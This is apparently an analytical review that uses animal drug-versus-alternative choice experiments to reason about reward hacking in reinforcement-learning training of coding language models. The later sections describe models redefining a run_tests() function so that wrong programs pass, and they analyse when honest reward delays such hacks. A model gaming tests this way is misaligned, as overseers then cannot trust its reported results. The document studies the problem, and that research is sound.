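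In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025), Nowak, Estes and colleagues gave rats a choice between sucrose and cocaine. Over the 21 trials of a single session, the number of presses needed for a sucrose pellet rose from one to 50, while a dose of cocaine always took three. The rats mostly chose sucrose in the early trials and cocaine in the later ones. After a day without food, males shifted back towards sucrose but females did not.

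Choice tests and tests with a single reward can also seem to give conflicting results. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes rats that would work harder for a drug than for saccharin when each was offered alone, yet chose saccharin when both were available. These findings are compatible if rats take a lot of saccharin when it takes little work to get, but give up on it sooner than on the drug as more work is required. How hard an animal will work for a drug is therefore a poor guide to whether an alternative that takes little work can replace it.

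### Substitutes and complements

The effect of a price change depends on how the two rewards are related. Substitutes serve a similar purpose, like butter and margarine, so if one becomes more expensive, people buy more of the other. Complements are worth more together, like a torch and batteries. Independent rewards are unrelated, so a change in their relative prices doesn't shift effort between them.

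To test whether a drug and an alternative reward are substitutes or complements, Beasley and colleagues gave each rat a budget of presses, such as 360, to divide between them. At first each reward required 12 presses. The experimenters then lowered the requirement for one reward and raised it for the other, adjusting the budget so that the change didn't simply let the rat earn more or less overall. If the rat shifted its presses to the reward that now required fewer, the two were substitutes. If it spent more presses on the other reward to keep taking the same mixture, they were complements. The rats didn't have to wait between choices, so the effects of one reward could influence the value of the next.

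Kearns brings together the results of this experiment and two others. The "break from shocks" in the table is a safe period that rats could earn in a chamber where they otherwise had to keep pressing to avoid electric shocks.

| Drug | Alternative | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Company | Partial substitutes |
| Cocaine | Saccharin | Independent |
| Cocaine | Break from shocks | Complements |
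| Heroin | Company | Independent |
| Heroin | Saccharin | Complements |
| Heroin | Break from shocks | Partial substitutes |

Kearns suggests that social contact can replace cocaine because both are stimulating, and that heroin can replace a break from shocks because both bring relief. But cocaine and social contact were weak substitutes in one experiment, where a 10% rise in the price of one increased consumption of the other by only about 2 to 4%. Substitution can also be one-way. In another experiment, sucrose substituted for nicotine, but not the reverse.

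An alternative reward may not protect an animal at all if it complements the drug, meaning that the animal wants the two together. If saccharin starts to require fewer lever presses relative to heroin, a rat that wants both in a fixed ratio will make a larger share of its presses for heroin. Adding something enjoyable to an animal's environment will therefore draw it away from a drug only if the new reward replaces what the drug provides.

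These relationships don't fully predict what animals choose. The table lists heroin and company as independent, yet Venniro's rats gave up heroin almost entirely for company. Saccharin and cocaine are also listed as independent, yet Lenoir's rats almost always chose saccharin. The design of the choice sessions may partly explain these preferences.

### What the animal can get elsewhere

Researchers call an economy closed if the animal can get a reward only during the session, and open if the animal can also get it at other times. One would expect an animal to favor rewards it can't get later.

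Kim and colleagues tested this with rats choosing between cocaine and saccharin. One group could get neither outside the session. A second group could take saccharin afterwards, and a third could take cocaine for three hours afterwards. As expected, the rats that could take saccharin afterwards chose cocaine more often during the session. Gunawan and colleagues later found the same with heroin. Monkeys also choose cocaine more often when they get food after the session.

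This result complicates the idea that a richer environment protects against drug taking. Extra saccharin made the rats' environment richer, but it also meant they no longer had to give up saccharin to take the drug. An alternative reward discourages drug taking partly because animals lose that reward when they take the drug. By the same reasoning, rewarding an agent for honest work on other tasks wouldn't in itself give it a reason not to exploit a loophole, since it would get that reward anyway.

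Company may be an exception, because Venniro's rats chose it even when they were housed with other rats. Drugs don't follow the rule either. Access to heroin after the session didn't change how often rats chose it during the session, and monkeys with 21 hours of access to cocaine after each session also chose it as often as before. Rats with access to cocaine afterwards chose it more often. Kim and colleagues thought these rats had learned to associate the taste of saccharin with the cocaine that followed, which put them off the saccharin.

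People do behave as the theory predicts. Smokers who could have free cigarettes after a session chose money over cigarettes more often, and opioid users did the same when they knew a free supply was coming. Kearns notes that experimenters can tell people what will be available later, whereas animals have to learn it from experience. But this difference doesn't explain why rats and monkeys take later food and saccharin into account but not later drugs.

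### Why scarce choices may exaggerate the effect

The number of choices an animal can make acts like its income. An animal with many choices can have plenty of both rewards, while one with few gives up a noticeable share of the alternative each time it takes a dose of the drug.

In 1980 Elsmore and colleagues let baboons choose between heroin and food throughout the day. With two minutes between choices, the baboons took about 80 of each. The experimenters then lengthened the gap in stages to 12 minutes. In economic terms, the baboons treated food as a necessity and heroin as a luxury. They took far less heroin but only slightly less food, so heroin's share of their choices fell sharply.

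Gunawan and colleagues found that the effect of scarcity on rats' choices between heroin and saccharin depended on whether the rats could also get saccharin after the session. They gave rats 540, 60 or 18 chances to choose between the two in a three-hour session. Among rats that could get saccharin only during the session, the share of chances spent on saccharin rose from about 30% to 70% as chances became scarcer. Among rats that could also drink saccharin afterwards, heroin's share rose instead, from about 4% to 40%. These rats still took less heroin in total when chances were scarcest, about seven doses (40% of 18 chances) compared with about 22 (4% of 540).

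Many of the experiments with the strongest protective effects gave animals very few choices. Rats in Venniro's experiments had 15 choices per session, which Kearns says may be a very low income. This could explain why they chose company over heroin even though neither reward substitutes for the other. With hundreds of choices, they might have taken plenty of both.

In Lenoir and colleagues' saccharin experiment, the schedule accounts for most of the difference in cocaine intake. The rats took about three doses a day, compared with about 30 when rats have free access for the same length of time. But the session allowed at most ten doses, two in the sampling trials and eight in the choice trials, so a rat that chose cocaine every time would still have taken about 20 fewer doses than a rat with free access. The saccharin can account for only about seven doses of the 27-dose difference. The rats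 did prefer saccharin, but the experiment doesn't show that offering it would cut free drug taking by 90%.

Long gaps between trials may also favour the alternative by letting the drug wear off. Vandaele and colleagues found that rats still under the influence of cocaine chose only cocaine, apparently because the drug suppresses appetite and makes saccharin less attractive. Some of Lenoir and colleagues' rats took cocaine for an hour before their choices and still switched to saccharin, but their choices were 10 minutes apart, long enough for a single dose to wear off.

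Habit is another possible explanation. In other experiments by Vandaele and colleagues, rats learned to choose water over cocaine and kept doing so after the experimenters gave them all the water they wanted. They often didn't drink the water they had chosen. The same rats took cocaine when it was the only option. Kearns reports evidence that levers that appear only occasionally encourage such habits. Habit is less likely to explain how the preference begins, because 24 of Lenoir's rats had first learned to choose the cocaine lever and quickly switched to saccharin when it became available.

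Animals with limited opportunities don't always choose the healthier reward. The monkeys in the 1978 experiment had at most 96 choices a day, about as few as the baboons had when the gap between choices was longest, and they chose cocaine. The rats that starved themselves for brain stimulation could eat for only an hour a day.

An alternative can also reduce drug taking when the animal is free to have both. *Effects of pharmacological and environmental manipulations on choice* (Marcus, Marsh and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with an exclusive choice. Rats could press one lever for the opioid fentanyl and another to avoid electric shocks. In the exclusive version, a rat that chose fentanyl also got a shock it couldn't escape. In the other version, both levers were available for an hour, and each press on the avoidance lever postponed the next shock. The prospect of shocks reduced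 fentanyl taking in both versions, and the rats consistently favoured avoiding them. In the exclusive version, they did so even when avoidance took 16 presses instead of one.

When both levers were available and each avoidance press prevented shocks for longer, however, fentanyl's share of presses rose and the rats received no more shocks than before. Avoidance now took less work, so the rats could take the drug without giving up safety. Avoiding pain is also a different kind of reward from food or company, so the experiment doesn't show that food or company would reduce drug taking as much when animals aren't forced to choose.

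An AI agent doesn't always have to give up the honest solution to use a loophole. It can write a program that solves the problem and also weaken the test. An experiment in which a rat must give up one reward to get the other is a poor model of that situation.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

Contingency management makes the trade-off explicit for people. Patients give regular urine samples and earn a reward for each one that is free of the drug. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes a programme in which the first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50 and each later one earned $1.50 more. Other programmes hold a prize draw, typically with a 68% chance of a prize worth about $1 and a 0.4% chance of one worth $100.

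Contingency management increases abstinence while the payments continue, but most of the benefit fades after they stop. *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* reviewed five meta-analyses covering 84 studies and 11,000 participants. It rated only two of the five as moderate quality and the others lower. In those two, contingency management increased abstinence at the end of treatment by 0.54 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect, compared with control conditions that ranged from no treatment to other active treatments.

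The payments look too small to work simply by making drug use more expensive. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* used a demand curve based on how much regular cocaine users said they would buy at different prices. On that curve, losing a $2.50 voucher should reduce cocaine use by only 1.6%. Across 27 studies, the predicted effect was typically less than half the observed effect. Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found that cocaine programmes work better than the size of the payments would predict, according to a summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *Contingency management for monosubstance use disorders*.

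The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who seek treatment already have other reasons to stop, and many programmes combine payments with other help. But *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* proposes that a small, concrete and immediate reward also changes how patients decide. They compare the drug with a specific alternative instead of asking whether it is worth its price, and this makes them more likely to stop and think. If that is right, part of the treatment's success depends on human deliberation and would not carry over to a learner that responds only to the size of its rewards.

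## Should a reward-maximising learner behave like the animals?

A learner that has settled on the behaviour with the highest reward has no reason to give up a loophole for honest work that brings less reward. Animals do sometimes take less of a drug in exchange for a lesser reward, mainly because each reward loses value as they get more of it, whereas an AI agent's points don't. But an agent starts training far from its best policy, and while it is still learning, rewards for honest work can slow the rise in hacking and under some conditions reduce it.

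### Matching and maximising

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two buttons that paid out food at different rates. The birds divided their pecks between the buttons in about the same proportion as the food they got from each. This is the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses on each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the animal gets from them. Suppose a rat gets 40 doses of a drug an hour from one lever and nothing from the other. Under matching, it should press only the drug lever. If the second lever then gives 10 pellets an hour, and a pellet counts the same as a dose, the drug lever's share of presses should fall to 80%. At 40 pellets an hour, it should fall to 50%. Even an alternative that gives few rewards should therefore draw some presses away from the drug.

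*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* cites evidence of matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, although animals usually choose the better option somewhat less often than the matching law predicts.

A maximiser behaves differently from the animals. If a hack earns 1 point and honest work earns 0.6 on average, the maximiser always hacks. It still always hacks if the honest average rises to 0.9, but stops completely if the average rises to 1.1.

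Herrnstein's pigeons may have been maximising reward after all, because their buttons ran on variable-interval schedules. On such a schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and stays available until the animal collects it. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* explains that even a much poorer option is therefore worth trying now and then, because food will eventually be there. According to *The active time model of concurrent choice*, matching gives the highest overall rate of reward when an animal chooses between two schedules of this kind. In other settings, matching earns an animal less reward than it could get, as *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* notes.

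In a programming problem, each attempt is rewarded with some probability, however long ago the agent last tried the same approach. Unlike the reward on Herrnstein's buttons, the reward for honest work doesn't build up while the agent is hacking. Suppose every response on the first option is rewarded with probability p₁ and every response on the second with probability p₂. Then R₁ = p₁B₁ and R₂ = p₂B₂, and the matching law can hold only if p₁ and p₂ are equal or the animal puts all its responses on one option. So even an agent that obeyed the matching law wouldn't split its effort between a reliable hack and less reliable honest work.

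### Satiation and separate needs

The animals in the choice experiments mixed drugs with other rewards, even when every choice was certain to be rewarded. Diminishing value is enough to explain this. Suppose a rat has ten choices a day, and the first dose is worth 10 units to it, the second 9, and so on down to 1. If the drug is the only reward, the rat takes ten doses. Now add food, with the first pellet worth 6 units, the second 5, and so on. The ten most valuable choices are now seven doses and three pellets. The rat takes 30% fewer doses, even though the first pellet is worth less than the first dose, and it is still maximising total value. If every dose were worth 10 and every pellet 6, it would take ten doses with or without the food.

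Drugs do seem to lose value to an animal that has just had some. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews computational models of addiction, including one that treats rats as keeping the amount of cocaine in their bodies near a set level. A rat presses a lever when the level falls too low and stops when it is high enough, which explains why it presses at different rates for different doses. Such a rat has time for other rewards.

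Animals also have separate needs, so a thirsty rat can't make up for a lack of water by eating. A standard agent receives a single number, in which a point from a loophole counts the same as a point from honest work. Designers could make each further point count for less, but under GRPO the agent's rewards on earlier problems still wouldn't affect how much the next pass is worth.

### When the hack replaces honest work

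An agent in training shifts its behaviour a little after each batch, so it isn't yet a reward maximiser. How fast it shifts towards a hack depends on how much reward its other behaviours get.

Suppose an agent has two options on each attempt. It can hack, which always gives a reward of 1, or work honestly, which gives a reward of 1 with probability s and otherwise 0. The agent has a score for each option and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. If it hacks with probability e, the log-odds of hacking, log(e / (1 − e)), equal the hack's score minus the honest score.

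The agent's average reward is e + (1 − e)s. Subtracting this from what each option pays gives the advantages:

hack: 1 − [e + (1 − e)s] = (1 − e)(1 − s)

honest work: s − [e + (1 − e)s] = −e(1 − s)

A plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the option's advantage multiplied by how often the agent chooses it. The hack's score therefore rises at a rate of e(1 − e)(1 − s), and the honest score falls at the same rate. The log-odds of hacking grow at the sum of the two:

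rate of growth = 2e(1 − e)(1 − s)

The factor 1 − s is the share of honest attempts that fail. Halving it doubles the time hacking takes to spread. With the learning rate as the unit of time, an agent that starts with a hack rate of 1% reaches 50% after about 54 units if honest work never succeeds, about 108 if it succeeds half the time, and about 541 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Hacking also spreads more slowly when it starts out rarer, taking about nine times as long from a hack rate of 0.1% as from 1%.

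The growth rate is positive for any s below 1, so honest reward slows the growth of the hack but never reverses it. At s = 1, the hack rate stops rising but does not fall.

This result depends on the hack always earning as much reward as an honest success. If the hack earns h on average, the last factor becomes h − s, and hacking declines whenever honest work earns more. The early test-rewriting attempts in Wu and Tang's experiment mostly failed, so h was low at first. An agent that could solve most of its problems might abandon such a hack before learning to do it reliably. In CoastRunners, circling earned the boat more reward than even perfect racing would have, so learning to race well would not have removed the incentive to circle.

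### One hack in a group of sixteen

GRPO brings out the same competition more vividly, because it compares attempts at one problem directly. Take 16 attempts at a problem, of which one is a successful hack, and give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. If K attempts earn the reward, each of them has an advantage of √((16 − K)/K), by a formula in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape this kind of training. The hack's advantage then depends on how many of the other 15 attempts pass honestly:

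| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 15 | 0 | (no failures) |

A single hack gets a large boost when no other attempt passes, but none when every honest attempt does. Deng and colleagues appeal to this effect when they suggest that hacks face "weaker competition" on problems where correct programs are rare.

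Each honest pass gets the same advantage as the hack, so three passes together get three times the hack's boost. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the 15 honest attempts, including the failures, total −1.73. Whether honest attempts become more or less likely therefore depends on what the model learns from the failures. It may learn to avoid particular mistakes or to avoid honest attempts in general, and the two-option calculation assumes the latter.

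### When the agent can get better at the task

If s is held fixed, training can change how often the agent works honestly but not how well. Real training usually changes both. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a policy that chooses directly among three actions, one of which earns no reward. If the other two earn equal rewards, GRPO on average favours whichever the policy chose more often at the start.

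An agent that starts out solving tasks more often than hacking them can come to hack less, even when both earn the same reward. For example, if it begins by failing 89% of the time, solving 10% and hacking 1%, the paper's equations give 98.6% solving and only 0.4% hacking by the time failures fall to 1%. If the starting rates of solving and hacking are swapped, the agent ends up hacking 98.6% of the time.

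The protection is only temporary if the hack earns more reward. In another of the paper's examples, the policy starts with an 80% chance of taking the unrewarded action, a 19% chance of taking an action worth 0.9 and a 1% chance of taking an action worth 1. At first, training moves the policy towards the action worth 0.9 because it takes that action more often. Later, training moves it towards the action worth 1.

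The three-action model assumes the agent can adjust solving and hacking separately, but in a neural network they share parameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checks that sometimes accept wrong answers, separates two influences on hacks as a share of all rewarded attempts. The first always raises that share, and it grows as hacks become more common. The second, which the paper calls "leakage", depends on whether the changes that turn failures into correct answers also make hacks more likely relative to correct answers. Leakage is negative in the three-action model, which is why a head start protects honest work. In a real network it could be positive, and hacks would then gain share however rare they were at the start.

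The two-option model fits best when the problems are too hard for the agent to master, so honest work keeps failing at about the same rate, while the three-action model suits problems the agent can learn to solve. Together, the models suggest that rewarding honest work best protects against hacking when correct answers become common before the agent finds the hack.

### Finding the hack, and staying near the starting model

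These calculations also assume that the agent sometimes tries the hack. If e is exactly zero, nothing changes, because training can't reinforce an action that never occurs. With a hack rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one hack, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could take over earlier when they generated more rollouts per problem, and they attributed this to a greater chance of discovering the exploit. Honest reward can lower that chance by making the agent more consistent, since an agent that nearly always writes an ordinary solution is less likely to stumble on an unusual one.

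Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. Deng and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty across some of their training runs. If β is its strength, the best policy in the two-option model no longer hacks all the time. Its odds of hacking are:

final odds = starting odds × exp((1 − s) / β)

With a starting hack rate of 1% and a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the final hack rate is 99.6% if honest work never succeeds, 60% if it succeeds half the time, and 7% if it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent trained this way would respond gradually to increases in honest reward, much as an animal does, and the protection would last as long as training continued. But the protection depends heavily on the penalty. If β is halved to 0.05, the final hack rate is 36% even when honest work succeeds 80% of the time.

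### When the hack adds to honest reward

Some hacks earn a bonus on top of the reward for doing the task, so an agent doesn't have to choose between the hack and the task. For example, a coding agent might get 1 point for solving a problem and a bonus from an automatic style judge, which it can fool by adding comments that praise the code.

If the hack adds a bonus b, an honest attempt earns s on average, where s is the honest success rate, and an attempt with the hack earns s + b. The difference is b whatever the value of s, so the incentive to hack is the same for an agent that always solves the problem as for one that never does. Under a plain policy gradient, the log-odds of hacking grow at 2e(1 − e)b. In economists' terms, honest reward can be a substitute for a hack that replaces honest work, but it is independent of a hack that adds a bonus.

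Under GRPO, difficulty matters again, because the method divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The following table shows how much a bonus of 0.1 adds to an attempt's advantage, compared with an attempt that has the same result on the task but no bonus. Each group has 16 attempts, and only one takes the bonus. That attempt also solves the problem, except in the first row, where no attempt does.

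| Attempts that solve the problem | Extra advantage from the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 4.13 |

When about half the attempts succeed, most of the spread in rewards comes from the difference between success and failure, so the bonus has little effect. When all of them succeed, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the tiny spread magnifies it. A bonus of 0.001 would then add as much advantage as a bonus of 0.1. Making a task so easy that every attempt passes would remove the incentive for a hack that replaces honest work, but under GRPO it would reinforce a bonus hack most strongly.

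In Deng and colleagues' setup, a program that both solves the problem and weakens its tests earns no more reward than one that does either alone. Weakening the tests then helps only if the program is wrong, so it becomes less valuable as the agent gets better at the task, just as in the two-option model. An agent can commit either kind of hack while doing the task properly, but only one kind adds reward when it does.

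### Redish's model of addiction

In all these calculations, a hack's value is exactly the reward it earns. In an influential model of drug addiction (Redish, 2004, *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*), by contrast, the value of a drug keeps rising with use, so alternatives gradually become less attractive.

The model uses temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method in which the agent estimates how much future reward to expect in each situation. After each step it compares the estimate, V, with what it got. Leaving out the discount for delay:

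δ = reward + value of the next situation − V

The agent then replaces V with V + ηδ, where η is the learning rate. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the estimate rises. Once the agent predicts a reward correctly, δ is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine carry the δ signal in the brain.

Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, however well the animal has predicted them. Redish represented this with an extra term, D, that learning can't cancel:

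δ = max(reward + value of the next situation − V + D, D)

Now δ never falls below D, so every dose raises the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D set to 0.025, as in Redish's main simulation, each dose would add at least 0.0025. After 400 doses, the drug's estimated value would have risen by at least 1, which equals the drug's ordinary reward in the simulation.

The simulated agents chose between the drug and an alternative worth between 0 and 3 units. They chose the drug less often when the alternative was worth more, and more often as they gained experience with the drug. Redish predicted that vouchers and other rewards for abstinence would work best early in the shift from casual use to addiction. Even heavily experienced agents responded somewhat to the alternative, because they chose in proportion to value instead of always taking the best option. Redish thought it "highly unlikely"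 that the value of a drug really grows without limit. A version of the model in which dopamine lost some of its effect with each dose kept all the values finite and gave similar results.

### Evidence against a runaway drug value

Redish's model made the unusual prediction that blocking would not occur with drugs. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In the model a drug always produces a positive δ, so a rat given a drug instead of food should keep learning about new cues.

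Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose on the other. On Redish's account the remaining lever should have kept gaining value with every dose, but the rats pressed it less. Redish accepts in the 2021 review that neither result fits the model.

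The same review finds support in Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*. They gave 134 male rats either food or nicotine along with lights and tones, and later measured how hard each rat worked to turn on the second cue. With food, the second cue drew 59% of lever presses if another cue had already predicted the food and 69% if it hadn't, which is normal blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, which did not differ significantly.

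This is weak support for the model. The nicotine rats as a whole didn't reliably learn about the second cue even when nothing should have blocked it, so there was little learning for blocking to prevent. The clearest sign of learning came from just seven rats, the ones that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. Jaffe and colleagues suggest why nicotine might differ from cocaine. Nicotine strengthens brief bursts of dopamine, whereas cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared away and tends to reduce the firing of the neurons that release it.

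Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested the model most directly in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. They recorded from single dopamine neurons while male rats heard tones that predicted sucrose, the opioid remifentanil or nothing. If the drug's value had grown without limit, the neurons should have responded most to the drug's tone. They responded about equally to the tones for the drug and for sucrose, even though the rats worked harder for the drug when the effort required kept rising. Rats with a history of opioids had stronger dopamine responses than drug-free rats to all the tones, including the one that predicted nothing. A second experiment, with levers and a different natural reward, also found similar responses to the drug and natural-reward cues.

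Other researchers have tried to repair the model. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises after long drug use, and the revised model predicts blocking. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that earlier models imply punishment right after a dose has no effect, even on new users. Animals ignore punishment only after long use. The paper proposes that a drug distorts the low-level systems that control habits more than the higher-level systems that plan.

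Whatever its merits for rats, the model is a poor guide to reward hacking by language models, because policy gradient methods have no counterpart to D. They measure every reward against the current average, so once all the attempts in a group succeed by hacking, their advantages are zero and the hack is not reinforced further. Redish's agent eventually chooses the drug over larger rewards, whereas a policy gradient agent keeps moving towards whichever behaviour earns more reward, as long as it still tries that behaviour. An agent that hacks 99% of the time rarely tries an honest solution, and about 85% of its groups of 16 attempts would contain none.

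### The snake and the drug seed

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied Redish's ideas to an artificial agent that could choose between a drug and a healthy alternative, both available at the same time. They used Snake, a video game in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds and grows with each one. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or its own tail. Their version always had two seeds on the board. The healthy seed was worth 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. The drug seed gave a larger immediate reward, k times as many points, but made the rest of the game harder by lengthening the snake by u cells.

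The grid had 64 cells, and the snake began with a length of four. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible move and gradually shifts towards the best one. Behzadan and colleagues compared three settings and trained 20 agents in each:

| Setting | Points for a drug seed | Growth from a drug seed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Mild drug | 30 | 4 cells |
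| Strong drug | 120 | 8 cells |

The baseline agents scored significantly higher than the others, even though drug seeds gave them no reward. In both drug settings, the agents ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have got stuck on a mediocre strategy, a problem that more exploration would fix.

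It's hard to call this addiction. Although the paper builds on Redish's theory, learning can cancel every term in its reward rule, so the drug seed is an ordinary reward with a delayed downside. Part of the lower score could also come from the game's rules, since a snake that runs into a drug seed by accident grows by several cells in the drug settings and by none in the baseline.

The strong drug setting also fails to meet the paper's sufficient condition for addiction, which is that (k − 1)/γ exceeds the number of free cells at the start. Here γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later, set to 0.9. With k = 6, (k − 1)/γ is about 5.6, but there were 60 free cells. Meeting the condition would take a k above 55, and the paper also requires u to be larger than k, so a single drug seed would nearly fill the board. Addictive behaviour could still appear, since the condition is only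 sufficient, but the experiment doesn't confirm the theory.

The snakes weren't reward hacking in the usual sense either, because they earned less reward than the baseline agents. Since every setting offered the same healthy seed on the same terms, the experiment can't show whether a better alternative would have made the agents eat fewer drug seeds.

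## Does easier honest reward during training delay or prevent hacking?

A coding model that can solve more of its training problems starts hacking later. In the most direct test, hacking took over in all ten runs on hard problems but in only six of ten on easier ones, and doubling the training on the easier problems made little difference. This is the best evidence that honest reward can suppress hacking during training. But a model can still learn a hack that earns half as much reward as honest success, and an easy task does little to prevent a hack that earns a bonus on top of the task reward.

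### Easier programming problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on LeetCode problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real tests, so a wrong answer can pass. The rewards were the same as in Wu and Tang's experiment, and again nobody prompted the model to hack.

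To vary the difficulty, the researchers had the model try each problem 16 times before training and then put together three sets of 992 problems. On average, the model succeeded in 20% of its attempts on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. They did ten training runs on each set, with the problems in a different random order each time. Each run lasted 400 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems.

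Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below about 6%. By this measure, all the runs on the hard set hacked, compared with 60% on the easy set. Hacking also became dominant about 70 steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001). When the loophole was closed after training, models trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than models trained on the hard set.

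The evidence that hacking starts later is stronger than the evidence that fewer runs hack. The number of hacking runs fell from ten to six, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven among 20 runs about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The easy set included problems that the model always solved and left out the hardest ones. The researchers made the hard set by removing every problem that the model had solved 16 times out of 16. The medium set was a random sample from a pool that still included those problems. For the hard set to average 20% and the medium set 38%, the pool must have held about 290 always-solved problems alongside the 992 hard ones. The easy set was the easiest 992 problems in this pool, so the 290 always-solved problems replaced the 290 hardest. Its average comes to 49% only if the model had almost never solved the problems that were replaced.

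On this reconstruction, the hard and easy sets shared about 700 problems. The other 290 in the hard set were problems the model almost never solved, and the easy set replaced them with 290 it always solved. A lone hack in a group of 16 gets its largest advantage, 3.87, when no honest attempt passes, and no advantage when they all pass. The replacement therefore removed the problems that most favored hacking.

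The easy set probably had little effect on honest learning at first, because under GRPO the model learns almost nothing about honest solutions from problems it always or never solves. This makes it less likely that the easy set delayed hacking just by slowing all learning.

### Did the easier problems prevent hacking or delay it?

Wong and colleagues continued all ten of those runs to 800 steps, about 13 passes through the problems, to find out whether hacking was merely slower on the easy set. Hack rates on the test problems barely changed in any run. Since the loophole was still open, this is what we would expect if the easy set prevented hacking rather than delayed it. But the evidence amounts to four runs of one small model, and the researchers didn't have the budget to extend the runs on the other sets.

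The counting method also favours the easy set. A run counts as hacking only if exploits outnumber correct answers, and a model with easier problems gives more correct answers. For example, if two models each exploit the loophole in 45% of attempts, a run with 35% honest solutions counts as hacking, while one with 50% does not.

The definition of an exploit has a similar effect because it excludes programs that replace the tests but would have passed the real ones, and such programs become more common as a model gets better at the task. The comparison between 400 and 800 steps used hack rates on a shared set of test problems, which are a fairer measure.

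Learning theory suggests why hacking might not become dominant. After many passes through the same 992 problems, the model may have learned to solve most of the ones it can learn to solve, which would leave few on which training still reinforces a hack.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also permanently suppress hacking, and these runs had one. But in a similar setup, Deng and colleagues normally used a penalty strength of only 0.001. That is a hundredth of the strength that gave lasting protection in the two-option model, and far too weak to stop a hack that regularly earns more reward than honest work.

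If the plateau occurs because the model has mastered the problems, the protection would last only while the model can solve its training problems. Adding harder ones later could make hacking more likely.

### Why starting with easy problems can backfire

Developers often use curriculum learning, which means training on easy problems first and harder ones later. Wong and colleagues recommend "curriculum learning or decreasing dataset difficulty" as a defence against hacking, but their experiment tested only the easier problem sets. Deng and colleagues tested the order of problems, and hacking began earlier with easy-first training than with many of the alternatives.

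Their evidence comes from 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3 model. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was the same rewritable test function, and the problems came from a similar set of 992. For the easy-first ordering, the researchers sorted the problems by how often the model solved them before training, then ran the training ten times. They suggest that this ordering puts most of the difficult problems late in training, when correct programs are rare and compete less with any hack the model has found.

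The two findings are compatible. Hacking gains the most reward on problems that the model can't solve honestly. An easier training set leaves out many of these problems, while an easy-first ordering keeps them all and groups them at the end, so it makes sense that only the easier set helps.

But under the two-option model from the previous section, grouping the hard problems shouldn't make hacking start sooner. In that model, hacking spreads in proportion to the share of honest attempts that fail, so the time to onset depends on how many failures have built up. Failures build up most slowly when easy problems come first, so hacking should start no earlier with that ordering than with any other. For Deng and colleagues' explanation to work, a run of hard problems must encourage hacking more than the same problems would if they were spread out, perhaps because a hack that takes hold on them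 spreads quickly to other problems.

Part of the effect may come from how they measured onset, which was by the hack rate across the attempts at each training step's problems. Suppose a model hacks 60% of its attempts at hard problems and 20% at easy ones. On a step with equal numbers of each, its hack rate is 40%, below the 50% threshold for onset. On a step with only hard problems, the same model's rate is 60%, which counts as onset. Testing every model on one fixed mix of problems during training would show how much of the difference is real.

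The researchers used their simulator to choose the orderings that delayed hacking by 96.6%. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model's next attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. At each step, it samples attempts using those probabilities, then updates the probabilities with a rule fitted to ten real runs of the smaller model. Across eight training recipes for the larger model, the simulator's predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for forecasts from five real runs of each recipe.

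Deng and colleagues used these predictions to pick four promising orderings from a set they had designed by hand, then trained real models on them. They compared these with four other orderings: random, easy problems first, the problems the model was most prone to hack first, and those same problems last.

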